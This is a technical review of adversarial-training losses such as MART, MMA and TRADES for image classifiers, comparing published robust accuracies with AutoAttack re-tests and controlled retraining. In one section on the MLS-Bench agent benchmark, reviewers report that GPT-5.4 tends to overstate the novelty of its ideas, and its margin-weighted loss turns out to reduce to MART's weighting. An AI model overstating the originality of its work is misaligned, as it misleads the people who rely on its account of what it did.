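Xu, Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence that adds a cosine-based term to existing training losses. They argued that its gains did not come from gradient masking, because stronger attacks did more damage than weaker ones, the loss changed smoothly around the images, and accuracy under SPSA was higher than without the new term. Adding the term to MART raised accuracy by 3.9 points under PGD, from 57.11% to 61.02%, but by only 0.4 points under AutoAttack, from 48.71% to 49.09%. Their SPSA results had already suggested that the PGD score was too high, since the new network scored 55.23% with a sample size of 512, almost 6 points below its PGD score.

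## How much of the claimed robust accuracy remained under AutoAttack?

AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than originally published for nearly every network that Croce and Hein tested, including networks trained with standard adversarial training and TRADES. A drop is therefore not by itself evidence against a loss function. The newer losses did worse only if their networks' accuracy dropped further, or if they lost an advantage that their papers had claimed.

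### How RobustBench tests a network

RobustBench ranks trained networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed epsilon, which for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm. Croce and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, test the networks themselves instead of copying figures from papers. Each entry lists the architecture and whether training used extra images, which they say gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.

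They exclude networks that make standard attacks fail without being much more robust. These are networks whose gradients with respect to the image are zero, networks with random outputs, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify.

AutoAttack's results were stable across four runs with different random seeds on one WideResNet-28-10, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points in accuracy. Each run took about 12 hours on one GPU. The measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved, since this suggests that the gradients are misleading. In the 2021 version of the leaderboard, only one network carried this warning, and it was not one of those discussed here. Restarting Square Attack 30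 times cut that network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

The table compares released CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies in percent. The AutoAttack figures for MART and GAIR-RST come from Croce and colleagues, and the others from Croce and Hein. The two numbers after "WideResNet" give the network's depth in layers and its width multiplier. TRADES has a slightly smaller epsilon of 0.031, or about 7.9/255.

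| Training | Architecture | Extra images | Epsilon | Clean | Claimed robust | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 8/255 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | −3.00 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 0.031 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 | −3.35 |
| MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | None | 8/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 41.44 | −5.74 |
| RST (TRADES loss) | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | 8/255 | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 | −2.97 |
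| MART | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | 8/255 | 87.50 | 65.04 | 56.29 | −8.75 |
| GAIR-RST | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | 8/255 | 89.36 | 59.64 | 59.64 | 0.00 |
| MMA, l2 norm | WideResNet-28-4 | None | 0.5 | 88.02 | 66.18 | 66.09 | −0.09 |

MART's claimed robust accuracy was measured with PGD-20, MMA's with the 320 attempts per image described earlier, and GAIR-RST's with AutoAttack itself, which is why GAIR-RST's figure did not change.

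Standard adversarial training, TRADES and RST each lost about three points, which seems to be the usual drop when AutoAttack replaces a PGD evaluation. MMA lost almost twice as much in the l-infinity norm, and MART lost almost three times as much.

### MMA: a large loss in one norm and almost none in the other

MMA's 41.44% is 2.6 points below the accuracy from standard adversarial training, but MMA used a much smaller network. The number of parameters grows with the depth and the square of the width, so the WideResNet-34-10 used for standard adversarial training has seven to eight times as many as MMA's WideResNet-28-4.

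Ding and colleagues trained a network of the same size as MMA's with standard adversarial training at 8/255 and measured 46.47% robust accuracy, 0.7 points below MMA. If AutoAttack lowered that figure by the usual three points, the network would score about 43.5%, two points above MMA under the same attack. This is an estimate, but Kanai and colleagues also found MMA well behind standard adversarial training when they trained both on the same architecture (discussed below).

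A careful evaluation with ordinary attacks would not have revealed that the MMA network's reported robust accuracy was too high. Croce and Hein ran 18 versions of PGD on the network, combining three losses with three step sizes, with and without momentum. Each version took 100 steps from five random starts. Accuracy stayed between 49.66% and 51.68% under all 18, above the 47.18% that Ding and colleagues had reported. Attacks that targeted one wrong class at a time reduced accuracy much further, to 41.74% for targeted DLR and 42.47% for targeted FAB.

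Ding and colleagues measured 52.92% robust accuracy for the released TRADES network at 8/255, and AutoAttack later gave 53.08% at a slightly smaller epsilon. Their attacks were therefore about as strong as AutoAttack on TRADES, but they overestimated MMA's robust accuracy by 5.7 points. As a result, TRADES's lead over MMA grew from 5.7 points to 11.6 under AutoAttack.

In the l2 norm, MMA's claimed robust accuracy held almost exactly. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left 66.21% robust accuracy and targeted DLR left 66.09%, so choosing a target class made almost no difference. This probably has more to do with the norm than with MMA, since Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss matters little for l2 attacks. MMA's score was the lowest of the five CIFAR-10 networks they tested in the l2 norm, some of which were larger.

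On MNIST with an epsilon of 0.3, AutoAttack lowered MMA's accuracy from 92.59% to 91.40%. MMA stayed ahead of standard adversarial training, which fell from 89.62% to 88.50%, and behind TRADES, which fell from 95.60% to about 92.8%. However, the gradient attacks each left the MMA network with at least 94.58% accuracy, while Square Attack left it with 91.42%. A gap this large would probably trigger the warning that AutoAttack now prints, so MMA's true robustness could be noticeably lower than 91.40%.

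### MART: the claimed order reversed

In tests by Wang and colleagues, MART led RST by 1.9 points under PGD-20, with the same architecture and amount of extra data. Under AutoAttack, RST beat MART by 3.2 points. RST's clean accuracy is also 2.2 points higher.

The 8.75-point fall may be between two different networks. The MART network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 87.50%, while the paper reports 86.30%. Wang and colleagues released one network with this architecture trained with 500,000 unlabelled images, and RobustBench probably tested that one, so the paper's figures may come from another training run or checkpoint. Higher clean accuracy often comes with lower robustness, which could explain part of the fall. But the clean accuracies differ by only 1.2 points, and that difference would have to account for more than three points of robust accuracy to restore MART's lead.

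MART's claimed lead over the semi-supervised method UAT++ also came from PGD-20. The group that developed UAT++ had claimed only 56.30% for its released network, a much deeper WideResNet-106-8. It must have used a stronger attack than PGD on cross-entropy, since AutoAttack's cross-entropy component still left 60.17%. The full AutoAttack lowered the claimed score by only 0.3 points, to 56.03%. The UAT++ and MART networks were thus about equally robust under AutoAttack, despite claims of 56.30% and 65.04%.

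On the 2021 leaderboard, MART ranks seventh among the eight WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with extra data. A WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra data reached 56.17%, within 0.1 points of MART. It used adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training.

MART's robust accuracy also varies more across classes. Croce and colleagues measured the spread across the ten CIFAR-10 classes relative to the average. More robust networks generally had a smaller relative spread, but MART's was noticeably larger than that of other networks with similar robust accuracy.

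GAIR-RST kept its claimed accuracy, but its lead over RST is only 0.11 points, or 11 test images. This exceeds the variation between runs of AutoAttack but not the variation between training runs. When Kanai and colleagues trained the same method three times on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was usually between 0.1 and 0.5 points. GAIR-RST also differs from plain GAIRAT, which did much worse when Kanai and colleagues trained it without extra images.

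### Does MART beat TRADES without extra images?

Wang and colleagues also released a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images, but neither appears on the 2021 leaderboard. The AutoAttack figures for this setting come from groups that trained MART themselves.

On CIFAR-10, MART usually has lower accuracy under AutoAttack than TRADES. It trailed by 1.9 to 2.5 points in the experiments by Kanai and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues described earlier. MART was ahead only in the MAIL paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues, where the gap was 0.3 points.

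Results on other datasets are more favourable to MART. Kanai and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN, which consists of photographs of house-number digits, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Their averages over three runs, in percent, were:

| Method | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 89.8 | 45.6 | 53.0 | 23.7 |
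| TRADES | 88.7 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 23.2 |
| MART | 86.9 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 23.9 |
| MMA | 93.9 | 41.0 | 60.6 | 18.4 |

MART beats standard adversarial training on SVHN by 1.3 points but trails TRADES by 2.5. On CIFAR-100, it leads TRADES by 0.7 points and standard adversarial training by 0.2, but loses about four points of clean accuracy. Kanai and colleagues suggest that MART improves on standard adversarial training on these datasets because it does more than weight the loss.

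MMA has the lowest robust accuracy in the table and by far the highest clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gains 7.6 points of clean accuracy over standard adversarial training and loses 5.3 points of robust accuracy. Someone who cares mainly about unperturbed images might accept that tradeoff, although it is not the purpose of MMA training.

### A single epsilon does not test MMA's main claim

Ding and colleagues mainly claimed that MMA gives good average robustness over many epsilons, which a ranking at 8/255 cannot refute. Croce and colleagues likewise note that MMA aims for robustness adapted to each input, and say that comparisons on their leaderboard should take such aims into account.

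Ding and colleagues did test a range of epsilons, using PGD and transferred perturbations. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for MMA with $d_{\max}$ = 32/255, standard adversarial training at 16/255 (PGD-16) and the released TRADES network:

| Epsilon | PGD-16 | MMA-32 | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.99 | 64.82 | 70.96 |
| 8/255 | 46.09 | 47.18 | 52.92 |
| 12/255 | 33.64 | 31.49 | 33.04 |
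| 16/255 | 22.73 | 18.91 | 18.23 |
| 20/255 | 13.37 | 10.16 | 8.34 |
| 24/255 | 7.01 | 4.77 | 3.57 |
| 28/255 | 3.32 | 1.97 | 1.40 |
| 32/255 | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Average of these | 23.21 | 22.51 | 23.65 |

MMA-32 has the lowest average of the three. It beats PGD-16 in Ding and colleagues' preferred average, 29.39% to 28.28%, only because that average includes clean accuracy, where MMA-32 leads by 15.5 points. PGD-16 is more robust at perturbations of 12/255 and above. MMA-32 is a better compromise than PGD-16 for mostly clean images and small perturbations, but TRADES is better than both there.

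MMA-32 beats TRADES from 16/255 upwards, but by at most 1.8 points, and that lead may not hold under stronger attacks. At 8/255, AutoAttack cut MMA's robust accuracy by 5.7 points and left that of TRADES almost unchanged. If MMA lost even half as much at 16/255 or 20/255, TRADES would lead there too. Settling this would require running AutoAttack at each epsilon.

The claim that MMA training is insensitive to its main setting is better supported, because the evidence for it is mostly clean accuracy, which does not depend on the attack.

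MMA also affects the network's confidence. Croce and colleagues found that most l-infinity networks on RobustBench are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities suggest. The only overconfident ones were the MMA network and a network with ordinary training. In the l2 norm, the overconfident networks were the one with ordinary training and two trained to enlarge margins, one of them with MMA. Anyone who uses the probabilities, for example to decide when a person should check an image, would have to lower the MMA network's confidence and raise that of most other robust networks.

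### Can a cheap attack at least rank networks?

The reversal of MART and RST shows that PGD does not overstate every network's robustness by about the same amount. If it did, its results could still be useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether the overstatement is similar across 42 networks. Their "budget" is the number of attack steps, with epsilon fixed, so their study does not address MMA's claim about many epsilons.

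They took image networks that other groups had already trained, froze them, and trained only a linear classifier on top to recognise 100 classes of photographs. They then attacked each network with PGD, first with 10 steps and then with 200, and measured the share of correctly classified images that survived. Survival fell from 60.1% at 10 steps to 8.4% at 200 for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Across all 42 networks, the rank correlation between survival at 10 steps and the drop from 10 to 200 steps was −0.006, so the 10-step result did not predict which networks would lose the most.

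Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in data that the short attack already produces. Let $L$ be the largest drop in an image's logit margin that a linear approximation predicts within the limit, $D_1$ the drop that one attack step achieves, and $D_{10}$ the drop after ten steps. They define drift as

$$\rho=\frac{D_{10}-D_1}{L}$$

Suppose two images both have a logit margin of 3 and $L=2$, and ten steps lower both margins by 2.4, leaving each image correctly classified with a margin of 0.6. If one step had lowered the first margin by 2.0 and the second by 1.0, their drifts are $(2.4-2.0)/2=0.2$ and $(2.4-1.0)/2=0.7$. Most of the second image's drop came from the repeated steps, so further steps are more likely to cause it to be misclassified. Multiplying all logits by a constant changes neither drift.

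A network's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the points it later lost. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points between the two attacks. Running the long attack on only the 11 networks with the largest drift would find 11 of these 17. Choosing 11 networks by survival would find 5, about as many as choosing at random. Running fewer long attacks saves compute, because the short attack took 2.15 GPU-hours for all the networks and the long one took 41.03.

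Huang and colleagues used pretrained networks from general model families, which differ from those trained with MART or MMA, and much smaller perturbations, with an l2 epsilon of 0.25 in the main tests. Their result concerns attacks that use too few steps, a problem that matters much less for adversarially trained networks. On the TRADES network, going from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The MMA network withstood 100-step attacks but lost more than eight points of accuracy when the attack aimed at specific classes. Drift measures the gain from more steps, so a low drift would not rule out a weakness to targeted attacks.

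## Do these losses still help when the rest of training is equal?

Released networks trained with different losses may also differ in how long they trained, how quickly the learning rate fell and which checkpoint their developers kept, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed the papers and code of about twenty adversarial training methods and found that these basic settings varied widely, even between methods that used the same architecture.

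### Settings that differ from paper to paper

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, which discourages very large weights. Adversarial training papers mostly use 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, and the differences add up over many updates. With a learning rate of 0.1, the usual momentum of 0.9 and batches of 128 images, a parameter that received no gradient from the loss would shrink by about 18% per epoch at 0.0005 and about 7.5% at 0.0002.

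The learning-rate schedule sets how large the updates are. Most recipes start at 0.1 and divide the rate by ten at two or three fixed epochs. Papers also differ in whether they stop early, which means keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images instead of the final one.

Batch normalisation, a less visible part of training, rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance. These come either from the current batch ("train mode") or from running averages over earlier batches ("eval mode"). Networks use the running averages at test time, but the programmer can choose either mode when PGD generates the training perturbations.

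Pang and colleagues' survey gives these settings for some of the methods discussed above:

| Method | Epochs | Learning rate cut at epoch | Weight decay | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry) | 200 | 100, 150 | 0.0002 | No |
| TRADES | 76 | 75 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| MMA | 128 | 51, 77, 102 | 0.0002 | No |
| RST | 100 | Gradual decline | 0.0005 | No |

MMA training also started from a learning rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1. The survey lists no early stopping for it, but Ding and colleagues chose their final networks by the average margin on held-out images. For MART, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a default weight decay of 0.0002 and a batch size of 128. Following each method's defaults, that study trained TRADES and MART with a weight decay of 0.0002 and a rival method, adversarial weight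 perturbation, with 0.0005. Any difference between adversarial weight perturbation and the other two therefore includes the effect of weight decay.

### Weight decay alone can reverse a ranking

Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with three weight decays and changed nothing else. With standard adversarial training, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy against ten-step PGD from 49.45% to 56.60% and against AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points.

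They repeated the test with the TRADES loss. The table shows accuracy in percent at an epsilon of 8/255, with batch normalisation in train mode for both losses.

| Weight decay | Standard, clean | Standard, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 | 84.50 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 | 84.04 | 53.83 |

At equal weight decay, TRADES leads standard adversarial training by 2.2 points in the first row and 1.6 in the second. But standard adversarial training at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002 by 1.3 points. If a paper trained its new loss at 0.0005 and copied its standard adversarial training baseline from an older paper that used 0.0002, it could report a gain of 3.5 points from the difference in weight decay alone.

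The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released scores 53.08% under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 0.031. Pang and colleagues retrained the same architecture five times with the higher weight decay and averaged 54.28% at that epsilon, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and 53.94% at 8/255. With the old weight decay, a single run of their recipe reached 51.85% at 0.031, less than the released network. The released network probably did better because its training stopped one epoch after the learning rate fell.

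Weight decay has a large effect on robust accuracy and little effect on clean accuracy. This is partly because small values make the network learn faster at first, and its robust accuracy on test images then starts to fall sooner. But when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before the decline began, the networks with small weight decay were still less robust. They also plotted slices through the input space, in which a weight decay of 0.0005 gave wider margins between images and the decision boundary. A few slices are weak evidence, but they suggest that an ordinary regulariser does some of what MMA training is designed to do.

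Other settings had smaller or more avoidable effects:

- Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cost the WideResNet-34-10 6.4 points under ten-step PGD. Raising the learning rate in proportion recovered all but 1.1 of them.
- Switching batch normalisation to eval mode while making perturbations raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points on the same network and changed AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.3.
- Stopping PGD soon after it succeeds, as friendly adversarial training does, raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.52%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 0.9 points and under AutoAttack by 1.9.
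- Increasing epsilon gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs made almost no difference at 8/255, which agrees with Ding and colleagues' result for PGDLS.

MART and MMA training both used a weight decay at which standard adversarial training does poorly, so their published scores may understate what the losses can do. Pang and colleagues warn that benchmarks of released networks can underrate a good method because of poor settings, but they did not retrain networks with either loss.

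### Robust overfitting and the last epoch

More epochs rarely hurt test accuracy much in ordinary training, but they can in adversarial training. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) credits Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) with discovering this problem, called robust overfitting. They found that it begins after the first learning rate cut and that early stopping is an effective remedy.

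Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured the size of this effect in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 60, 90 and 120. The final network correctly classified 89.3% of a sample of training images under AutoAttack, but only 37.2% of the test images. Stopping at epoch 60, the best checkpoint, gave 45.4% on the test images, about 8 points higher.

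When a paper reports results at the last epoch, a loss can look better simply because it overfits less. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) say in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that Rice, Wong and Kolter obtained improvements similar to those of TRADES and MART just by stopping standard adversarial training early.

In Wang and colleagues' results, MART's lead over standard adversarial training shrinks from 8.1 points at the last epoch to 5.9 at the best epoch under PGD-20, and from 6.1 to 3.9 under the CW attack. Roughly 2 points of the last-epoch lead under either attack came from the baseline's decline after its best epoch. The rest must come from the loss, the training recipe or the weakness of the attack.

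### MART retrained under one recipe

Stutz and colleagues also trained MART, TRADES and several other methods with the same network, schedule and number of epochs. They tried four values of MART's penalty weight $\lambda$. For early stopping, they saved a checkpoint every five epochs and kept the one that did best under PGD on 500 test images. They measured accuracy on 1,000 other test images. The accuracies here are percentages converted from the paper's error rates, and the clean figures are for the last epoch.

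| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, last epoch | AutoAttack, early stopping | PGD-20, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 79.8 | 37.2 | 45.4 | 47.7 |
| MART, λ = 1 | 79.5 | 38.8 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| MART, λ = 3 | 79.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| MART, λ = 6 | 78.5 | 39.0 | 45.3 | 50.8 |
| MART, λ = 9 | 77.9 | 41.2 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
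| Adversarial weight perturbation | 78.6 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 51.1 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 81.5 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 48.3 |

At the last epoch, MART is 1.6 to 4.0 points ahead of standard adversarial training. With early stopping, none of the four versions is ahead. A paper could still report a gain by evaluating with PGD-20, as the last column shows. With $\lambda=6$ and early stopping, MART leads by 3.1 points under PGD-20 but trails by 0.1 under AutoAttack.

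Stutz and colleagues tested on 1,000 images and trained most versions only once, so the small differences are uncertain. At 45% accuracy, the standard error from the sample size alone is about 1.6 points. The dip at $\lambda=3$ is probably noise. But four versions in a row showed no gain, so a MART advantage of several points under AutoAttack is unlikely in this setup.

MART's last-epoch gain is also easy to get without a new loss. Standard adversarial training with a much stronger weight decay of 0.01 reached 41.1% at the last epoch, almost the same as MART's best result, with clean accuracy 3.6 points higher.

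Stutz and colleagues studied why MART overfits less. They tracked the cross-entropy on perturbed test images, which climbed to about 4 under standard adversarial training but ended at 2.6 for MART with $\lambda=6$. Most of the extra loss under standard training came from misclassified images, as expected, since MART's loss is designed for them. But the error rate barely improved. A network that assigns 10% probability to each of the ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so a loss far above that means confident wrong answers. If the correct class's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.07, the loss on that image falls from 3.9 to 2.7, but the answer is still wrong.

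They also tested two simpler ways of treating misclassified training images. One left the images unperturbed, and the other perturbed them to raise the loss for the predicted class instead of the correct one. The final robust accuracies were 38.2% and 37.6%, respectively, only slightly above the baseline's 37.2%. With early stopping, both methods did worse than the baseline.

The main subject of the study was flatness, which is how little the adversarial loss rises when someone disturbs the network's parameters at random. Across all the networks, flatter ones had a lower adversarial loss on test images, with a correlation of 0.85. On the study's scale, where lower means flatter, standard adversarial training scored 1.21, MART 0.73, TRADES 0.57 and adversarial weight perturbation, which optimises for flatness directly, 0.35. MART also fitted the training images less closely, withstanding AutoAttack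 on 79.2% of them instead of 89.3%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that popular variants of adversarial training work largely as regularisers that keep the network from fitting its training images completely. On this account, MART is a moderately strong regulariser, and weight perturbation is a better one. (The study has no run that combines the two.)

A network that overfits less can still be less robust. Stutz and colleagues also measured the released MART and RST networks on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. Robust accuracy was 10.7 points lower on the test images than on the training images for MART and 21.6 points lower for RST, but RST's robust accuracy on the test images was still 2.0 points higher than MART's.

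### A second test on a larger network

Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust networks. To compare losses, they used a WideResNet-28-10, a weight decay of 0.0005 and early stopping on a separate validation set. They trained two networks per setting and kept the one with the better validation result. They attacked that network with AutoAttack's improved form of PGD, first on cross-entropy and then on the DLR loss, and added a targeted attack that is not part of AutoAttack. On two released networks, this combination gave results within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. The extra images in the last two columns are the 500,000 that RST introduced. All figures are percentages.

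| Loss | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

Without extra images, MART and TRADES both beat standard adversarial training by 1.1 points of robust accuracy. MART lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and TRADES by 2.1, so TRADES has the better trade-off. With extra images, TRADES keeps a lead of 1.0 points and MART no longer has one. Gowal and colleagues conclude that TRADES, unlike MART, improves on standard adversarial training in both settings. Their result for TRADES contradicts Rice, Wong and Kolter, because TRADES stayed ahead even when both methods used early stopping.

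The standard adversarial training figures are averages over ten networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. A lead of 1.1 points is therefore probably real, though choosing the better of two networks slightly favours the newer losses.

MART scored 58.25% under AutoAttack when trained with Gowal and colleagues' recipe, up from 56.29% for the released MART network, which has the same architecture and also used 500,000 extra images. Some of MART's shortfall on RobustBench is therefore due to its original training recipe rather than its loss. But standard adversarial training reached 58.41% under Gowal and colleagues' recipe, so the better training closed MART's gap without putting it ahead.

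Gowal and colleagues also found that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking against weak attacks such as PGD-20. In the most extreme case, a very large WideResNet-70-16 trained on extra images had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Judged by PGD-20 alone, this network would have seemed far more robust than any other at the time. The best network of this size in the study, which did not use MART's published recipe, reached 65.88% under the stronger attacks.

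### How much the loss matters beside other changes

These studies also show how the effect of a loss compares with that of other changes. The first row of the table below comes from Pang and colleagues, the next two from Stutz and colleagues, and the rest from Gowal and colleagues. Each row starts from standard adversarial training and gives robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack or Gowal and colleagues' near-equivalent.

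| Change | Network | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10 | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.5 |
| Early stopping | ResNet-18 | 37.2 | 45.4 | 8.2 |
| Weight averaging on top of early stopping | ResNet-18 | 45.4 | 47.0 | 1.6 |
| Larger network (WideResNet-34-20) | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.80 | 52.91 | 2.1 |
| 500,000 extra images | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.80 | 58.41 | 7.6 |
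| TRADES loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.80 | 51.91 | 1.1 |
| MART loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.80 | 51.93 | 1.1 |
| MART loss, both with extra images | WideResNet-28-10 | 58.41 | 58.25 | −0.2 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses that average as the final network. In its simplest form, the average after each update is 99.75% of the old average plus 0.25% of the current parameters. It needs no extra gradient computation and no change to the loss. Gowal and colleagues found that, when training without extra images, it helped as much as switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES.

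When Pang and colleagues combined their most useful settings, the total gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, especially on large networks. The larger network in the table also needs about five times as many parameters as the smaller one for its 2.1 points, 186 million against 36 million.

When every method stops early, changing the loss improves robust accuracy by at most about two points in these controlled comparisons. That is less than the effect of a common difference in weight decay and far less than the effect of more data. Gowal and colleagues combined larger networks, weight averaging, a smoother activation function and other small improvements, which raised the best robust accuracy from 53.74% to 57.20% without extra images and from 59.53% to 65.88% with them.

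### The top of the leaderboard

The RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern. In the list that Croce and colleagues maintained as of early 2026, the first ten networks scored between 67.31% and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the leading one dated from 2024. The table gives each network's architecture but not its loss. The titles of the underlying papers show where their makers looked for improvement:

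- Two entries, including the first, come from a study of how robustness scales with network size and data.
- Two come from a paper on training with images from better diffusion models, which are image generators.
- Two modify a network after training by making its internal signals sparser.
- Two combine a robust classifier with a second classifier.
- One comes from a study of how to design robust architectures.
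- One, in ninth place with 67.73%, introduces a loss. It reworks the KL divergence, the quantity that TRADES uses as its penalty.

None of these titles refers to misclassified examples, input margins or instance weights. The highest entry from the family of losses discussed here is DyART, Xu and colleagues' method for controlling how the decision boundary moves, which ranks 18th with 63.89%. GAIR-RST is 34th and MART is 53rd, while MMA's score is far too low for the top 58. HAT, which tries to keep margins from growing too large, is 21st with 62.83%.

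With the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture, MART scores 56.29%, DyART 63.89%, and the 2023 network trained on diffusion images 67.31%. All three used extra images, but not the same ones, so the 11-point gap between MART and the 2023 network cannot be attributed to the loss. The gap does show how much improvement was possible by means other than weighting examples.

Extra training images and network size explain much of the remaining spread. Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 has 65.87% on the list with extra images and 57.14% without, a difference of 8.7 points. Their smaller WideResNet-28-10 has 62.76% with extra images, about 3 points below the larger network.

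A low rank does not prove that a loss is useless. Nobody seems to have trained MART or GAIRAT at the scale of the top entries, and a loss that adds one point to a small network might also add one to a large network. But developers competing for the top places had a strong incentive to adopt any loss that reliably added a point, and nothing in the list suggests that they adopted these losses.

### An AI agent's attempt at a margin-weighted loss

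*MLS-Bench*, the benchmark for AI agents mentioned earlier, includes adversarial training as one of its 140 tasks. The task provides the equal conditions that many papers lack. An agent may rewrite the training attack and loss, but the data, networks, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and test attacks are fixed. The agent starts with working code for ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and adversarial weight perturbation. It has 20 actions, including at most three test runs, to find a better method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

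GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, wrote a method that it named Adaptive Anchor-Margin Adversarial Training. Its attack maximises cross-entropy plus a term that grows as the strongest wrong logit catches up with the correct one. Its loss has three parts: ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image, cross-entropy on the perturbed image against a blend of the true label and the clean prediction, and a margin term

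$$\log\big(1+e^{\,\max_{k\neq y}z_k-z_y}\big)$$

on the perturbed image. The last two parts carry a weight that depends on the clean image,

$$w = 0.35+0.65\,\max\{1-p_y,\;\sigma(-m)\}$$

where $m$ is the logit margin and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The weight is meant to emphasise images with a low margin or low confidence. The two images from the MART example above, one misclassified and one correctly classified, would get weights of 0.87 and 0.48. MART's own weights for them are 0.8 and 0.2, so GPT-5.4's scheme is gentler.

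The margin has no effect in this formula. If $p_o$ is the probability of the strongest wrong class, then $\sigma(-m)=p_o/(p_o+p_y)=1-p_y/(p_o+p_y)$. Since $p_o+p_y\le 1$, this is never larger than $1-p_y$, so the weight is always $0.35+0.65(1-p_y)$. This is MART's weight, rescaled so that it never falls below 0.35. The margin still affects the attack and the third part of the loss.

The experts who reviewed the submissions called this the most distinctive of the five agents' methods and noted that only GPT-5.4 had explicitly considered the logit margin. GPT-5.4's method outscored Qwen 3.6 Plus's variant of TRADES, described earlier, only on MNIST, the easiest of the three datasets. Qwen's variant ranked first among the five on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and last on MNIST.

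The evidence on whether this loss beat the human-designed baselines is less direct. *MLS-Bench* gives the worst baseline a score of 0 and the best a score of 50. Over the eight tasks on trustworthy machine learning, which also cover privacy and the removal of learned data, GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4, the highest of the five models, while the best human methods averaged 45.6. An average over eight tasks doesn't show whether this particular loss beat MART or TRADES, but it gives no reason to expect that it did. The benchmark's reviewers found that agents mostly recombine parts of the baselines they see and that GPT-5.4 tends to overstate the novelty of its ideas. A margin weight that reduces to MART's is an example of both.

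## Should training push harder on misclassified examples or hold back?

MART perturbs misclassified images by up to the full epsilon and gives them most of the KL penalty, whereas MMA training leaves them unperturbed. MART's approach is based on Wang and colleagues' subset experiment, in which leaving these images unperturbed sharply lowered robust accuracy. Most later methods are closer to MMA training and weaken the attack on misclassified images. Ge and colleagues noted in 2023 that MART focuses on the images that friendly adversarial training is designed to avoid.

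### Stopping the attack soon after it succeeds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training (FAT) in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network misclassifies an image, so the perturbed image can end up deep among images of another class, a problem they called cross-over mixture. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal signals for the two classes were clearly separate on clean images, heavily mixed after 20 PGD steps, and mostly separate when PGD stopped at the first error.

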